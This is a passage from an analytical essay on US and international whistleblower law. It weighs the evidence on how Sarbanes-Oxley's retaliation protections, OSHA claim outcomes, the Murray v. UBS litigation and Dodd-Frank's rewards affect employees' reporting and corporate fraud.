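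The apparent effect of Sarbanes-Oxley on reporting depends on the year chosen. The share of witnesses who reported misconduct fell by 11 points between 2003 and 2005, then recovered to what was a record high in 2011. The Ethics Resource Center partly credited corporate ethics programs, noting that 83% of witnesses reported misconduct in companies with strong ones. Moberly thought this pointed to some influence from Sarbanes-Oxley, which had pushed companies to build such programs. The rate peaked in 2017 and was back to 64% by 2023, the same as in 2003.

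The recent decline included the kind of wrongdoing that Congress was worried about. Between 2017 and 2023, the reporting rate for falsified or manipulated financial information fell by 35%. The polling company Gallup also found a decline. In *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior*, Wetherell and Pendell put the reporting rate at 40%, seven points lower than before the pandemic. Gallup's figure is far below ECI's, which shows how much these rates depend on the questions and the people who answer them. In a newer poll of about 1,000 Americans, Outten & Golden's *Trust @Work* (2026), 33% said fear of the consequences would stop them from reporting. That result can't be added to the earlier series because it measures what people predict they would do, not what witnesses did.

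ECI's methods have changed too much for small movements in its figures to mean anything. The survey moved from landline telephones towards online panels, and in 2013 the Ethics Resource Center noted that people answered differently by telephone and online. ECI's *The Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023) warned that it had updated its questions on reporting and retaliation. The figures for 2017 differ by six points between ECI publications, about as much as the fall from 2020 to 2023.

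A bigger problem is that the survey wasn't designed to test Sarbanes-Oxley, which mainly protects people at listed companies who report fraud. The survey covers all kinds of misconduct, including bullying and misuse of the internet, at both listed and private companies. A useful test would compare reports of financial fraud at listed companies with those at similar private ones, before and after 2002, but the published trends combine the two kinds of company. Since the law applied throughout the period in the table, it can't by itself explain why reporting rose in some years and fell in others.

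In 2023, employees of companies with at least a partly developed ethics program were nearly three times as likely to report misconduct as employees of companies with a rudimentary one, according to ECI's survey. That fits Moberly's hopes for the internal channels. However, companies that invest in these programs may also have better managers, which could explain some of the difference. ECI, whose sponsors include large companies and the accounting firm Deloitte, has also long promoted such programs.

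Among employees who reported misconduct, the share who said they had suffered retaliation fell from 66% in 2020 to 49% in 2023, but reporting fell too. Employees who worked mainly at clients' premises or other changing sites were the most likely to report (78%) and the most likely to say they had suffered retaliation for it (74%). This may be because more persistent reporters provoke more retaliation, or because people who expect retaliation stay silent and so are not counted in the retaliation figures. It is also doubtful that retaliation fell, since the Institute of Business Ethics found a rate of 44% among US employees in 2021 and 49% in 2024.

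### The mortgage employees

The fraud that preceded the 2008 financial crisis was a severe test of the Act. Lenders had made many subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people who may be unable to repay, and banks had bundled them into securities and sold them to investors. Many employees of these companies later said they had reported lending fraud years before the crash.

Eileen Foster ran fraud investigations at Countrywide Financial, then the country's leading mortgage lender. She and at least thirty colleagues say they told company officers that fraud was systemic. Richard Bowen, a vice president at Citigroup, says he sent emails and weekly reports as the share of defective mortgages in his division rose to as much as 80%. The journalist Michael Hudson found more than sixty employees of twenty financial institutions with similar stories.

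Moberly reads these accounts as a sign that employees did what Congress had hoped, which may give the Act too much credit. Hudson found his sources by searching court and government records for retaliation claims, so he was bound to find people who said they had spoken up and suffered for it. His method can't show how many others saw the same fraud and kept quiet, or whether the people he found reported because of the law. Some, like Foster, had jobs that required them to look for fraud.

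The accounts are stronger evidence about what happens after a report. Most of these employees told managers and executives, whom the audit committee channel was meant to bypass, though Bowen says he also informed directors. The lending continued anyway. A board may also have less reason to listen when fraud is making the company money than when an officer is hiding losses, as at WorldCom. So even if the Act encouraged these reports, it did not bring the fraud to light in time to prevent the losses.

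### What happened after employees complained

The accounting professor Jaron Wilde, in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (2017), studied companies' behavior rather than employees' willingness to report. Wilde obtained records of retaliation complaints that employees made to OSHA between 2003 and 2010. The complaints involved 317 public companies, according to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*, and Wilde compared these companies with a control group. After a complaint, financial misreporting and aggressive tax avoidance fell significantly relative to the control group. The effect lasted at least two years beyond the year of the complaint.

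In *New Study Finds That Whistleblowers Deter Corporate Malfeasance*, Constantine Cannon, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, called this "empirical proof" that US whistleblower laws both protect people and deter wrongdoing.

The first half of that claim doesn't follow. Sarbanes-Oxley applied to public companies whether or not an employee had complained, so comparing companies with and without complaints can't show whether the law made anyone more willing to report. Nor does it show that the law protected anyone, since everyone who filed a complaint alleged that the employer had already retaliated. Fear of having to compensate the employee is also an unlikely reason for the improvement, because OSHA rejected nearly all the Sarbanes-Oxley claims it decided in those years.

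In Newswise's *Whistleblowers Make a Difference*, Wilde says that after a complaint, managers know that the SEC or another regulator may start looking at them more closely, and that in theory they respond by being less aggressive. This fits the finding that tax avoidance fell along with misreporting, because managers who expect an investigation have reason to be careful about everything investigators might examine, not just the subject of the complaint.

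The allegation itself could also have reduced misreporting. A complaint might tell directors about a problem that executives had hidden, and the directors might fix it even if they weren't thinking about the SEC. Or misreporting might have been about to fall anyway, since employees are probably most likely to clash with their managers when the accounts are at their worst, and companies at their worst tend to improve. A control group deals with this only if its companies had been misreporting just as much. Researchers could separate the effect of scrutiny from these other explanations by comparing complaints that regulators looked into with similar complaints that they ignored.

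The Act may still have helped indirectly. The right to sue gave employees a reason to put their story on an official record, and managers seem to have responded to that record even though the employees usually lost. But if scrutiny made the difference, a confidential tip to the SEC might have improved companies' accounts just as much, without an employee first having to suffer retaliation.

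## How often do retaliation claims succeed, and what does that do to the risk of reporting?

Employees lose most of the retaliation claims that reach a ruling. Between 2018 and 2023, OSHA, which hears Sarbanes-Oxley complaints first, ruled for the employee in about 2% of the ones it decided. In a study of 37 countries, whistleblowers won about a fifth of the decisions on the merits. If settlements count as relief, employees got relief in nearly a third of the complaints OSHA resolved in 2018 under all the laws it enforces. But even those odds only slightly reduce the harm a person can expect from reporting.

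### Why the early Sarbanes-Oxley claims failed

*Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) analyzed more than 700 Sarbanes-Oxley cases from roughly the Act's first three years. Moberly got OSHA's decision letters through a freedom of information request and added every decision by the Labor Department's administrative judges, who hear appeals. Most research on employment claims instead uses published court opinions, which by one estimate cover less than 15% of the discrimination complaints that people file.

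OSHA decided 361 complaints and ruled for the employee in 13 (3.6%). The judges decided 93 cases and ruled for the employee in six (6.5%). In the next fiscal year OSHA resolved another 159 cases, and employees won none of them.

Many of these employees lost before anyone asked why the company had punished them. They had to file on time, show that the Act covered both their employer and their report, and only then show that the report had contributed to the punishment. Moberly recorded the reasons that OSHA and the judges gave when they ruled for an employer, often more than one per case:

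| Reason for ruling against the employee | OSHA | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| The employee filed too late | 18.8% | 33.8% |
| The Act did not cover the employer | 15.4% | 28.9% |
| The Act did not protect the report | 18.2% | 24.1% |
| The report did not contribute to the punishment | 35.5% | 21.7% |
| The employer would have done the same anyway | 11.7% | 14.5% |

Employees had 90 days to file after learning of the punishment, and almost nobody got an extension. In one case, an employee and a company agreed to put off any claim while they discussed a settlement, and the company promised not to object that the claim was late. The judge dismissed it as late anyway. The only employee who got an extension had complained to the wrong agencies and missed the deadline by two days. She won, but the department's review board later overturned the decision for an unrelated reason.

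The question of which employers the Act covered was nearly as damaging. The Act applies to listed companies and to any "contractor, subcontractor, or agent" of one. Large companies often employ people through privately held subsidiaries, and judges disagreed early on about whether the Act protected those employees, so a worker's rights could depend on which company in the group had hired her. Judges rejected 24 cases because of the employer's status, and in ten of them the employer was a subsidiary of a listed or foreign company.

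Judges and the review board also read "protected" narrowly. They expected employees to be extremely specific about the illegal conduct, and they refused to protect people who had reported fraud in general rather than fraud involving securities. The second restriction is hard to reconcile with the Act, which lists mail and wire fraud separately. Judges held a factual hearing in only 26 of their 93 cases.

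Counting only the claims that passed these legal tests, Moberly calculates that employees won 10.7% before OSHA and 55.6% before the judges. The second figure appears to come from just nine cases, too few to show how a typical claim would have fared. But Congress had deliberately set a burden of proof that favored employees, and Moberly thinks OSHA was misapplying it, partly because the agency lacked the money to investigate properly. According to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA’s whistleblower program*, a later audit by the Labor Department's inspector general found that about 80% of these investigations in the year to October 2009 missed at least one of eight essential steps.

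Low win rates are common in employment disputes, so the figures don't prove hostility to whistleblowers in particular. In the same period, the federal agency that handles discrimination complaints found for the employee in 5.2% of age cases and 14.1% of sexual harassment cases. Plaintiffs won about 13% of employment cases in federal court between 1979 and 2000, compared with 53% of other cases. An employer's motive is hard to prove, and the employer usually holds the documents. Still, airline whistleblowers won 9.8% of their cases at OSHA, more than twice the Sarbanes-Oxley rate, even though Sarbanes-Oxley was modeled on their statute.

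### Wider coverage, fewer wins

Congress and the courts later removed several of these obstacles. In 2010 Congress doubled the filing deadline to 180 days, as Moberly had proposed, and made clear that the Act covers subsidiaries whose finances appear in a listed company's consolidated accounts. In 2011 the review board stopped requiring that a report relate specifically to fraud against shareholders. In 2014 the Supreme Court extended the Act to employees of private contractors that work for listed companies.

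The win rate then fell, though it should have risen if narrow readings had been the main reason it was low. According to OSHA's yearly tables, the agency found for the employee in nine Sarbanes-Oxley cases and dismissed 466 between fiscal years 2018 and 2023, a win rate of 1.9%. But another 156 cases settled, making up 19% of all outcomes, compared with 12% in Moberly's study. Among complaints that employees did not withdraw or take elsewhere, the share that were won or settled rose from 17% in that study to 26%.

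The Act seems to have become weaker if we count only formal rulings, but stronger if we also count settlements. The second reading seems more plausible, because an employer with a bad case has more reason to settle when it can no longer win on a technicality. But the settlements may not be a sign of a stronger Act, since settling also saves an overworked investigator from having to finish the case, and some of the settlements may have been small.

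OSHA's workload has grown since 2023, the latest year with outcomes on its *Data and Statistics* page as of May 2026. Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that advises employers, reports in *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections* that OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025. The agency accepted 3,352 complaints in 2025, up from 3,243 in 2023. Its 2027 budget request would move Sarbanes-Oxley and other claims unrelated to workplace safety to a new Office of Civil Rights, along with 38 of the 114 staff.

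### Fourteen years of Murray v. UBS

An employee can also move a retaliation claim from the Labor Department to federal court, as Trevor Murray did. Murray wrote research on commercial mortgage securities for the Swiss bank UBS. He told his supervisors that traders were pressing him to slant his reports in their favor, and UBS fired him in 2012.

In 2017 a New York jury awarded $903,300 to a mortgage market analyst whom UBS had fired. He had asked for at least $3 million, according to American Banker's *UBS ordered to pay $903,000 for firing mortgage market analyst*, and the judge urged both sides to settle, warning of lengthy appeals and a possible retrial. The court later added about $1.8 million for his legal fees, roughly twice the jury's award.

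The judge's warning was accurate. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York threw out the verdict because the judge had not told jurors that Murray needed to prove retaliatory intent. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that an employee has to show that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment, but not that the employer meant to retaliate.

The appeals court then threw out the verdict a second time, by two votes to one, in February 2025. The trial judge had told jurors that Murray's report was a contributing factor if it "tended" to affect the decision to fire him in any way. As Insurance Journal (2025) reports, the majority held that a contributing factor must "actually cause or help cause" the dismissal, not merely influence it.

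The distinction affects what an employee has to prove. Few managers write down that they are firing someone for whistleblowing, so an employee often has little evidence beyond the manager's knowledge of the report and a dismissal soon afterwards. According to ABA Banking Journal (2025), Murray argued that the New York court's ruling prevented plaintiffs from relying on that kind of evidence and departed from the accepted standard. His lawyers, Herbst, Ashmore and Korenbaum (2025), asked the Supreme Court to decide what "contributing factor" means. The Court had left that question open the year before, and the answer affects whistleblower laws in several industries. In *Brief in Opposition*, UBS's lawyers, Scalia, Hungar and colleagues (2025), began with the Act's wording, which forbids punishing an employee "because of" a protected report.

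The Supreme Court declined to take the case again, so the stricter reading stands in the appeals court's territory, which includes Wall Street. Law360's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al* records that the trial judge ordered a full retrial on February 19, 2026, and dismissed the case the next month after the two sides agreed to settle. Bloomberg Law's *UBS Settles With Ex-Strategist Who Claimed to Be Whistleblower* (2026) notes that the dispute was 14 years old by then.

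A researcher counting outcomes would have recorded Murray's case as a win in 2017, a loss in 2022, pending again in 2024, and another loss in February 2025. The case has since settled, so it would no longer count in the win rate.

### Claims in 37 countries

The widest count of cases outside the United States comes from the International Bar Association and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that represents whistleblowers. The study, by Feinstein and colleagues, found no published decisions in 22 of 37 countries. In the other 15, whistleblowers won 80 of the 379 cases that courts or tribunals decided on their substance, a merits win rate of 21%. This rate leaves out procedural dismissals and settlements.

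Britain and the United States supplied more than two-thirds of those 379 decisions, so the overall rate mostly reflects two legal systems. National rates vary widely:

| | Period | Final decisions | Whistleblower won | Merits win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 2018 | 224 | 31 | 17% of 184 |
| US federal employees | 2016 | 100 | 7 | 11% of 65 |
| US private employees | 2018 | 29 | 5 | 31% of 16 |
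| South Africa | 2003–2019 | 33 | 7 | 25% of 28 |
| Japan | to 2019 | 30 | 1 | 4.5% of 22 |
| Serbia | 2017–2019 | 16 | 12 | 80% of 15 |

The row for US federal employees covers only decisions by the Merit Systems Protection Board under the Whistleblower Protection Act. The row for private employees combines more than a dozen statutes, with only 16 decisions on the merits between them.

Japan's record is less bleak than it looks. In four more of the 30 cases the employee won because the dismissal or transfer was an abuse of the employer's authority, which is easier to prove under Japanese law than retaliation. These employees got money by filing a whistleblower claim, though not under the whistleblower law. Counting them, five of 30 succeeded, or about 17%. (Feinstein and colleagues give Japan's win rate as one in 22 in one place and one in 30 in another.)

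Serbia's 80% success rate calls for more caution because the researchers found no published court decisions there and relied on figures from Pištaljka, an organization whose lawyers represent whistleblowers. Pištaljka may have taken on stronger cases, or may know more about the ones it won. Serbian law may also help explain the high rate, since it puts special emphasis on interim relief. Courts granted this relief in 10 of the 11 cases where the whistleblower asked for it. In Britain, only four of the 224 claimants had asked for it, and one succeeded.

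### Australia and Canada

Feinstein and colleagues graded national whistleblower laws as written. Australia tied for the highest score and Canada tied for the lowest, but whistleblowers had not won a ruling in either country.

The researchers found three cases under Australia's 2013 law for federal employees and contractors. One settled, and the whistleblower lost the other two. In both losses, the court also ordered the whistleblower to pay the employer's legal costs, although the law allows this only if the claim was vexatious or baseless or the claimant behaved unreasonably. Australia strengthened its protections for private employees in 2019, too late for cases under them to be included in the count.

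A Canadian federal employee's reprisal case can reach the tribunal only if an official called the Integrity Commissioner approves it. By January 2020 the commissioner's office had received 358 reprisal complaints, and only eight whistleblowers, in six disputes, had reached the tribunal. Three of those disputes settled. The tribunal decided two, both against the whistleblower, and each took more than six and a half years from the first complaint. The sixth was on hold while another court considered a related case.

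Three Australian cases and two Canadian rulings are too few to calculate a meaningful win rate. In Canada, hundreds of people tried to use the law, but hardly any reached a tribunal. It's unclear why Australia had so few cases. Few people may have faced retaliation, most cases may have settled early, or victims may have seen no point in suing.

### Why the win rate misleads

A win rate covers only the claims that nobody settled or abandoned. In an invented country, 100 employees file claims, 30 of them strong and 70 weak. Employers settle 27 of the strong claims and fight the rest, so judges see three strong claims and 70 weak ones, and the win rate is about 4%. In a second country with the same law and the same claims, employers never settle, so judges see all 100 claims and the win rate is 30%. Employees with strong claims may be better off in the first country, because 27 of those 30 get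 paid without a trial.

The same OSHA caseload can look hopeless or fairly encouraging, depending on whether settlements count as successes. In fiscal 2018, under all the laws it enforces, OSHA ruled for 44 employees and dismissed 1,637 complaints, a win rate of 2.6%. Another 695 complaints settled. If those are included and counted as successes, 31% of employees got some relief.

Feinstein and colleagues give the 31% figure in an appendix, but they give 19.6% in their main text. OSHA divides settlements between two columns, and counting only one gives 19.6%. There is no obvious reason to leave out the other, so 31% is the better figure.

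A settlement is not always a victory for the employee, however. Some employers pay a small sum to avoid the cost of a hearing, and others pay to keep an accusation of fraud out of the news. Moberly asked the Labor Department how much employees had received in Sarbanes-Oxley settlements but had not received an answer by the time his study appeared. He found that about 17% of the employees who lost at OSHA settled afterwards, a higher share than had settled before the ruling. Either these claims were stronger than OSHA thought, or the employees had become willing to accept less.

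Withdrawals are just as hard to interpret. Of the 92 employees who withdrew their cases from the judges, 45 said they were going to federal court, perhaps because they thought a jury would give them more. Others admitted they couldn't prove retaliation, and some gave no reason.

Weak claims also lower the win rate, but we learn little from them about how the law treats genuine whistleblowers. An employee fired for poor work may honestly believe that an old complaint was the real cause. In Britain, almost half of the whistleblowers with cases in 2018 represented themselves, and they were far less likely to win at the final hearing. Some of them had weak cases that no lawyer would take, but others probably had good cases and couldn't afford a lawyer.

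Other omissions make the law look better than it is. A win rate leaves out people who never filed because they missed the deadline, couldn't afford to sue, or were told by their lawyer that the law didn't cover them. It also counts a ruling for the employee as a success however little the employee received, and Feinstein and colleagues say that whistleblowers often "lose by winning". One successful claimant in Malaysia got $734. Two in Moldova got $505 and $3,040, and winners in Serbia typically got between $1,000 and $2,000. In the United States, one private-sector employee received more than $650,000 in back pay, but another got about $2,000, with punitive damages still to come.

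Losing can cost much more. Tribunals ordered ten of the losing British claimants to pay the other side's costs as well as their own. Courts did the same to four whistleblowers in South Africa and four in New Zealand, where the researchers found only about a dozen cases.

### What are the odds worth to a witness?

In the model from the first section, the expected loss from reporting is r(L − S), the chance of retaliation times the loss that the law doesn't make up for. The numbers in the following example are illustrative, though the starting value for r is close to the share of identified federal whistleblowers who described reprisals or threats in 2010.

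Suppose the chance of retaliation is 0.36 and retaliation would cost the witness $300,000. If she sues and wins, she recovers 60% of the loss, or $180,000. Her legal costs are $30,000 whether she wins or loses. With no law, the expected cost of reporting is 0.36 × $300,000, or $108,000.

If she has a right to sue and a 13% chance of success, her claim has an expected value of 0.13 × $180,000, or $23,400, which is less than her legal costs. She wouldn't sue, so S is zero and the law doesn't help her. Suing makes financial sense only if her chance of success exceeds one in six.

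| | S, net value of suing | Expected cost of reporting | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | – | $108,000 | – |
| 13% chance of success | $0 (she doesn't sue) | $108,000 | none |
| 19.6% chance of success | $5,280 | $106,099 | 1.8% |
| 31% chance of success | $25,800 | $98,712 | 8.6% |
| No right to sue, but r falls to 0.25 | – | $75,000 | 30.6% |

With the higher of the two OSHA figures, the right to sue is worth almost five times as much, but it still removes less than a tenth of the employee's expected loss. Even that is probably an overestimate, since it assumes that every settlement restores 60% of what the employee lost. Reducing the chance of retaliation to 25% would lower the expected loss far more. For compensation alone to lower it as much, the employee would need a 68% chance of winning a claim or settling it.

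At these odds, a claim's value to the witness depends heavily on who pays the lawyers. If she also had to pay $30,000 towards the employer's costs when she lost, a claim with a 31% chance of success would reduce the expected cost of reporting by only 1.7%. If her lawyer instead charged nothing up front and took a third of any winnings, the reduction would be 12.4%. Even the claim with a 13% chance would then be worth bringing, though a lawyer might well refuse to take it.

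The example also leaves out the delay in payment. Compensation that arrives after several years doesn't pay the mortgage in the meantime, and most people would value it at less than its face amount.

The right to sue could still help indirectly by making employers less likely to retaliate, even if employees seldom win, provided they sue often enough to worry managers. An employer that faces a 31% chance of paying $180,000 has an expected bill of $55,800, plus its own legal costs and the bad publicity. For a big company, the legal costs may be the larger threat, as Murray's $1.8 million in fees suggests. There is little sign of this deterrent effect among US federal employees, since reprisals against identified whistleblowers became more common after Congress strengthened the law in 1989.

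### Do witnesses know the odds?

Probably few employees know how likely a retaliation claim is to succeed. In the surveys described earlier, many didn't even know whether a law covered them. None of the reported survey results include an estimate of the chance of winning a claim.

Advocates, journalists and employers' lawyers have also misjudged the odds. When Sarbanes-Oxley passed, a leading whistleblower advocate called it "the promised land", and *Business Week* predicted that life would get a bit easier for whistleblowers. After employees won a few early cases, employers' lawyers warned that the Act was too generous. Two of them wrote that a single decision for an employee "looms as a foreboding omnipresence" over companies. Moberly later calculated that employees' win rate in those years was 3.6%.

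Better information is hard to find. Most settlements are confidential, so whistleblowers don't know how others fared, as Feinstein and colleagues point out. OSHA publishes the number of settlements but not what employees received, which is the figure a witness would most want. Most of the 37 countries had no published rulings either.

This ignorance could increase or reduce reporting. A witness who has read about a large award may overrate her chances and report when she would otherwise have kept quiet. Another whose colleague spoke up and lost everything may stay silent, even though her own claim would probably settle. An experienced employment lawyer could correct both of them, but many people don't see one until they have already reported and their employer has retaliated.

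Large employers are better informed about retaliation claims than witnesses are, because their lawyers handle these claims repeatedly and know roughly what each one costs to fight or settle. If few claims under a law succeed in court, that may therefore have more effect on employers' decisions to retaliate than on witnesses' decisions to report.

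## What did Dodd-Frank add, and was it the protection or the reward that worked?

The evidence is better for the reward than for the protection. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offered people who report securities violations a share of the penalties, a way to stay anonymous and a stronger right to sue over retaliation. Because all three were introduced together, we can't tell from the many tips that followed which provisions mattered. Under the older False Claims Act, court rulings raised the expected reward without changing the protection, and whistleblowers filed about 7% more lawsuits. In 2018 the Supreme Court removed some of Dodd-Frank's protection but left the reward unchanged, so that ruling could be used to test the effect of protection by itself.

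### Three changes at once

Congress passed Dodd-Frank after the 2008 financial crisis. The Act requires the SEC to pay people whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains that the award is 10% to 30% of the money collected and that the person must have volunteered original information. Someone can help a great deal and still get nothing if the SEC collects no money. In one 2025 case, a whistleblower identified key witnesses and documents, but the SEC had collected nothing by the time it ruled on the award.

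The Act also lets people report wrongdoing without revealing their identity to their employer. The SEC must keep it confidential, and they can report anonymously through a lawyer, though they have to identify themselves before they collect an award.

The new right to sue over retaliation is stronger than the one in Sarbanes-Oxley, which stayed in force:

| | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
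| Where a claim starts | OSHA | Federal court |
| Time to file | 180 days | Usually six years |
| Lost pay | Repaid once | Repaid double |
| Covers people who report only internally | Yes | Not since 2018 |
| Reward | None | 10% to 30% of penalties collected |

In the earlier model, Dodd-Frank raised R (the reward) from zero, lowered r (the chance of retaliation) by hiding the witness's identity, and raised S (the compensation the witness expects) by doubling back pay. If more people then report, we can't tell from the increase alone which of these changes persuaded them.

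### What the tips show

The SEC received about 3,000 tips in fiscal 2012, the program's first full year. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* reports more than 52,000 tips over the first ten years, when the agency paid over $1.1 billion to 214 people. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, the most in any year so far, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for February 2026* (2026).

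Awards have been much less steady. They peaked at nearly $600 million in 2023. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) records $255 million for 47 people, and the total fell to about $60 million for 48 people the next year. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports 65 awards worth more than $158 million in fiscal 2026, the latest year.

Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips in 2025. Everyone else sent about 15,000, still roughly three times the yearly average for the first decade. Anyone can send the SEC a tip, and a former orthopedic surgeon in Brazil received $4.5 million for exposing kickbacks at the medical device maker Zimmer Biomet. Many of the people who sent tips in 2025 probably had no job at stake, and a ban on retaliation by employers can't have persuaded those people. The most common subjects that year were market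 manipulation (28%) and offering fraud (27%), in which someone deceives people into investing. Customers and investors often see these things for themselves. Only 11% of tips were about companies' disclosures and finances, where employees usually know the most.

Even a count limited to employees would have the problems described in the first section. People may also have learned from publicity about huge awards that the SEC takes tips.

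Tips reached a record number in 2025, when awards were at their lowest since 2017, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Money may still have mattered, because awards usually come years after the tips that earn them. People in 2025 may have been responding to the large payments of earlier years.

### When courts raised the reward

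The False Claims Act offers a better test. Congress passed it in 1863 to stop suppliers from cheating the Union Army. A private person who knows of fraud against the government can sue on its behalf. The suit stays secret, usually for about two years, while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to join. A successful whistleblower gets a larger share of the money recovered if the department doesn't join.

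In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied 5,138 of these suits from 1994 to 2012. They used three appeals court rulings, each of which made suing more profitable in one region of the country. In 1994 the court for the western states decided that the government could not block a settlement in a suit it hadn't joined, which gave whistleblowers more bargaining power. In 2002 a court in the Midwest allowed damages to exceed the amount in the original complaint. In 2007 another midwestern court approved penalties far larger than the damage.

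Each ruling bound only the trial courts in its own region, so the researchers could compare the change in lawsuits there with the change elsewhere over the same years. The rulings did not alter the Act's ban on retaliation, which applied in every region. So if lawsuits rose more in the affected regions, the reward is the most likely cause.

Affected courts received 6.9% more suits. An average court received just under three a year, so the increase was about one extra suit per court every five years. The Justice Department also spent 36.5% longer investigating the average suit, which Dey and colleagues take as a sign that whistleblowers were bringing more valuable information.

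There are two other possible explanations for the rise in suits. The department itself might have become keener on these cases, but suits that it started without a whistleblower rose much less. Whistleblowers who would have sued anyway might also have chosen courts with better rewards, since they can sue wherever the company does business. The researchers found no fall in suits elsewhere, but this only partly rules out that explanation, because the affected courts made up about 14% of the sample. If all courts were equally busy, a drop of just over 1% in the others would account for the whole increase and would be hard to detect.

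The result may not apply to someone who still has a job to protect. Among the 897 employees who had complained internally before suing, 37% said in their lawsuits that the company had already fired them, and only about 20% described no retaliation. A bigger reward may persuade someone who has lost her job to hire a lawyer, but that doesn't show it would persuade someone still employed to risk being fired.

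### Does the reward cover the loss?

Dey and colleagues estimate a whistleblower's expected reward at about $140,000, by multiplying an 18.5% chance of a settlement by an average settlement of $3.8 million and a 20% share. A reward of this size would outweigh the $108,000 expected cost of reporting in the previous section's example, even for someone with no right to sue.

But the $140,000 is an average, and more than four in five suits end without a settlement. Those who get a reward wait four years for it on average. The estimate also depends heavily on which suits are included. The average settlement was about $15 million among employees' suits for which the researchers had court papers, and using that figure would make the expected reward several times larger.

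The study compares the reward with an income loss of 7.3% to 8.6%, or $5,500 to $6,500 a year, measured one, five and ten years after the suit. The loss is relative to people of the same sex and similar age who held similar jobs at the same company. At that rate, $140,000 would cover more than twenty years of lost income. However, the study used the median income in each person's neighborhood, not the person's own income. Someone who lost half her salary but stayed in her house would appear to have lost nothing, so the real losses may be considerably larger.

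### Less suspicious accounts

Rewards might also reduce fraud by making managers fear being reported. *Do Corporate Whistleblower Laws Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Lee) tested this using state pension funds. Between 1987 and 2010, many states passed their own versions of the False Claims Act. Under some of them, accounting fraud at a company counts as fraud against the state if the state's pension fund owns the company's shares. Anyone who exposes such a fraud can claim a reward, wherever the company is based.

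A company could therefore become exposed to one of these laws because a state passed it or because a pension fund bought its shares. Lee compared companies that became exposed with others that had not, and found that exposure reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7%.

The same laws made it possible to study Dodd-Frank, which otherwise has no obvious control group because it applied to every US listed company at almost the same time. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, reasoned that the Act should matter less to companies exposed to a state law, whose managers already faced the threat of paid whistleblowers. They followed more than 1,800 companies from 2008 to 2014. After Dodd-Frank took effect, the probability of fraud at newly exposed companies fell by 12% to 22% relative to companies already exposed, depending on the statistical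 model.

"Probability of fraud" here means the F-score, a number calculated from a company's accounts. It rises with warning signs such as large gaps between reported profits and cash received. The F-score doesn't depend on anyone catching the fraud, so it doesn't rise just because more whistleblowing makes more fraud visible. But it measures how suspicious the accounts look, so it could fall without any drop in fraud if managers made their accounts look more ordinary while continuing the fraud, or if managers who had never committed fraud became more cautious.

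Berger and Lee also combine their result with an outside estimate that 11.2% of large listed companies are committing fraud at any time, and conclude that Dodd-Frank prevents fraud at about 1.9% of large companies. This calculation treats a 17% fall in the score as a 17% fall in actual frauds, so the 1.9% figure is best read as a rough guess. The study period also begins in the financial crisis. Pension funds don't choose shares at random, so the companies they owned may have recovered from the crisis differently from the rest.

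A study by Wiedman and Zhu also points towards deterrence (*Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018).

Neither of Lee's studies cleanly separates the reward from the protection. The state laws followed the federal False Claims Act, which pays rewards and bans retaliation, and Dodd-Frank offered both along with secrecy. Two details favor the reward. Employees in both groups of companies already had Sarbanes-Oxley's protection throughout the period, so the scores fell in 2011 because of something Sarbanes-Oxley didn't offer. And the state laws had a larger effect where whistleblowers stood to gain more money. But states that pay more may also enforce their laws harder, which managers would have reason to fear too.

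### The case against paying whistleblowers

Critics of rewards worry that money will attract false or trivial claims. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019), an early draft of the False Claims Act study, raised this concern because only 30% of the suits settled. The 2021 version more usefully tested whether the suits got worse when the reward rose. The share that settled went up by about 3%, and so did the share that the Justice Department joined.

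The rise in settlements is weak evidence that the claims improved. The 1994 ruling took away the government's power to block some settlements, and the other two raised what a company could lose at trial. Either change could lead companies to settle more often even if the claims were no better. The Justice Department's decisions to join cases are stronger evidence, since the department has little reason to take on a hopeless case.

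It's also doubtful that the result carries over to the SEC. A False Claims Act suit requires a court filing and usually a lawyer who thinks it can win, but a tip is free to send. The two people who sent 12,000 tips in 2025 had sent more than 14,000 the year before. The SEC can permanently bar people who repeatedly make frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five in 2025, but its staff still have to sort through the tips.

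Dey and colleagues found no sign that the prospect of payment sends employees straight to the government before companies can fix problems themselves, which is another objection to rewards. After the rulings, the share of suits in which the employee had first complained internally did not fall, and the estimate makes a drop of more than about 1.5 percentage points unlikely. They also cite earlier interviews in which nearly all the insiders had first tried to solve the problem at work, and few had set out to sue.

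These findings cover only people who sued. Reports that managers resolve don't become lawsuits, so if rewards led some employees to skip a manager who would have fixed the problem, the study might miss part of that change. The SEC doesn't require people to use their company's internal system first, but it tries to encourage them by paying more to those who do.

Investors don't seem to have expected the program to do companies much harm. Baloria, Marquardt and Wiedman (2015), in *A Lobbying Approach to Evaluating the Whistleblower Provisions*, looked at share prices around 21 events connected with the new rules and found that US companies' shares did better than those of foreign companies that the rules didn't cover. They conclude that investors expected the average US company to benefit. But share prices could have moved for other reasons on those days, and an investor's view of the rules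 is weak evidence of how employees would respond to them.

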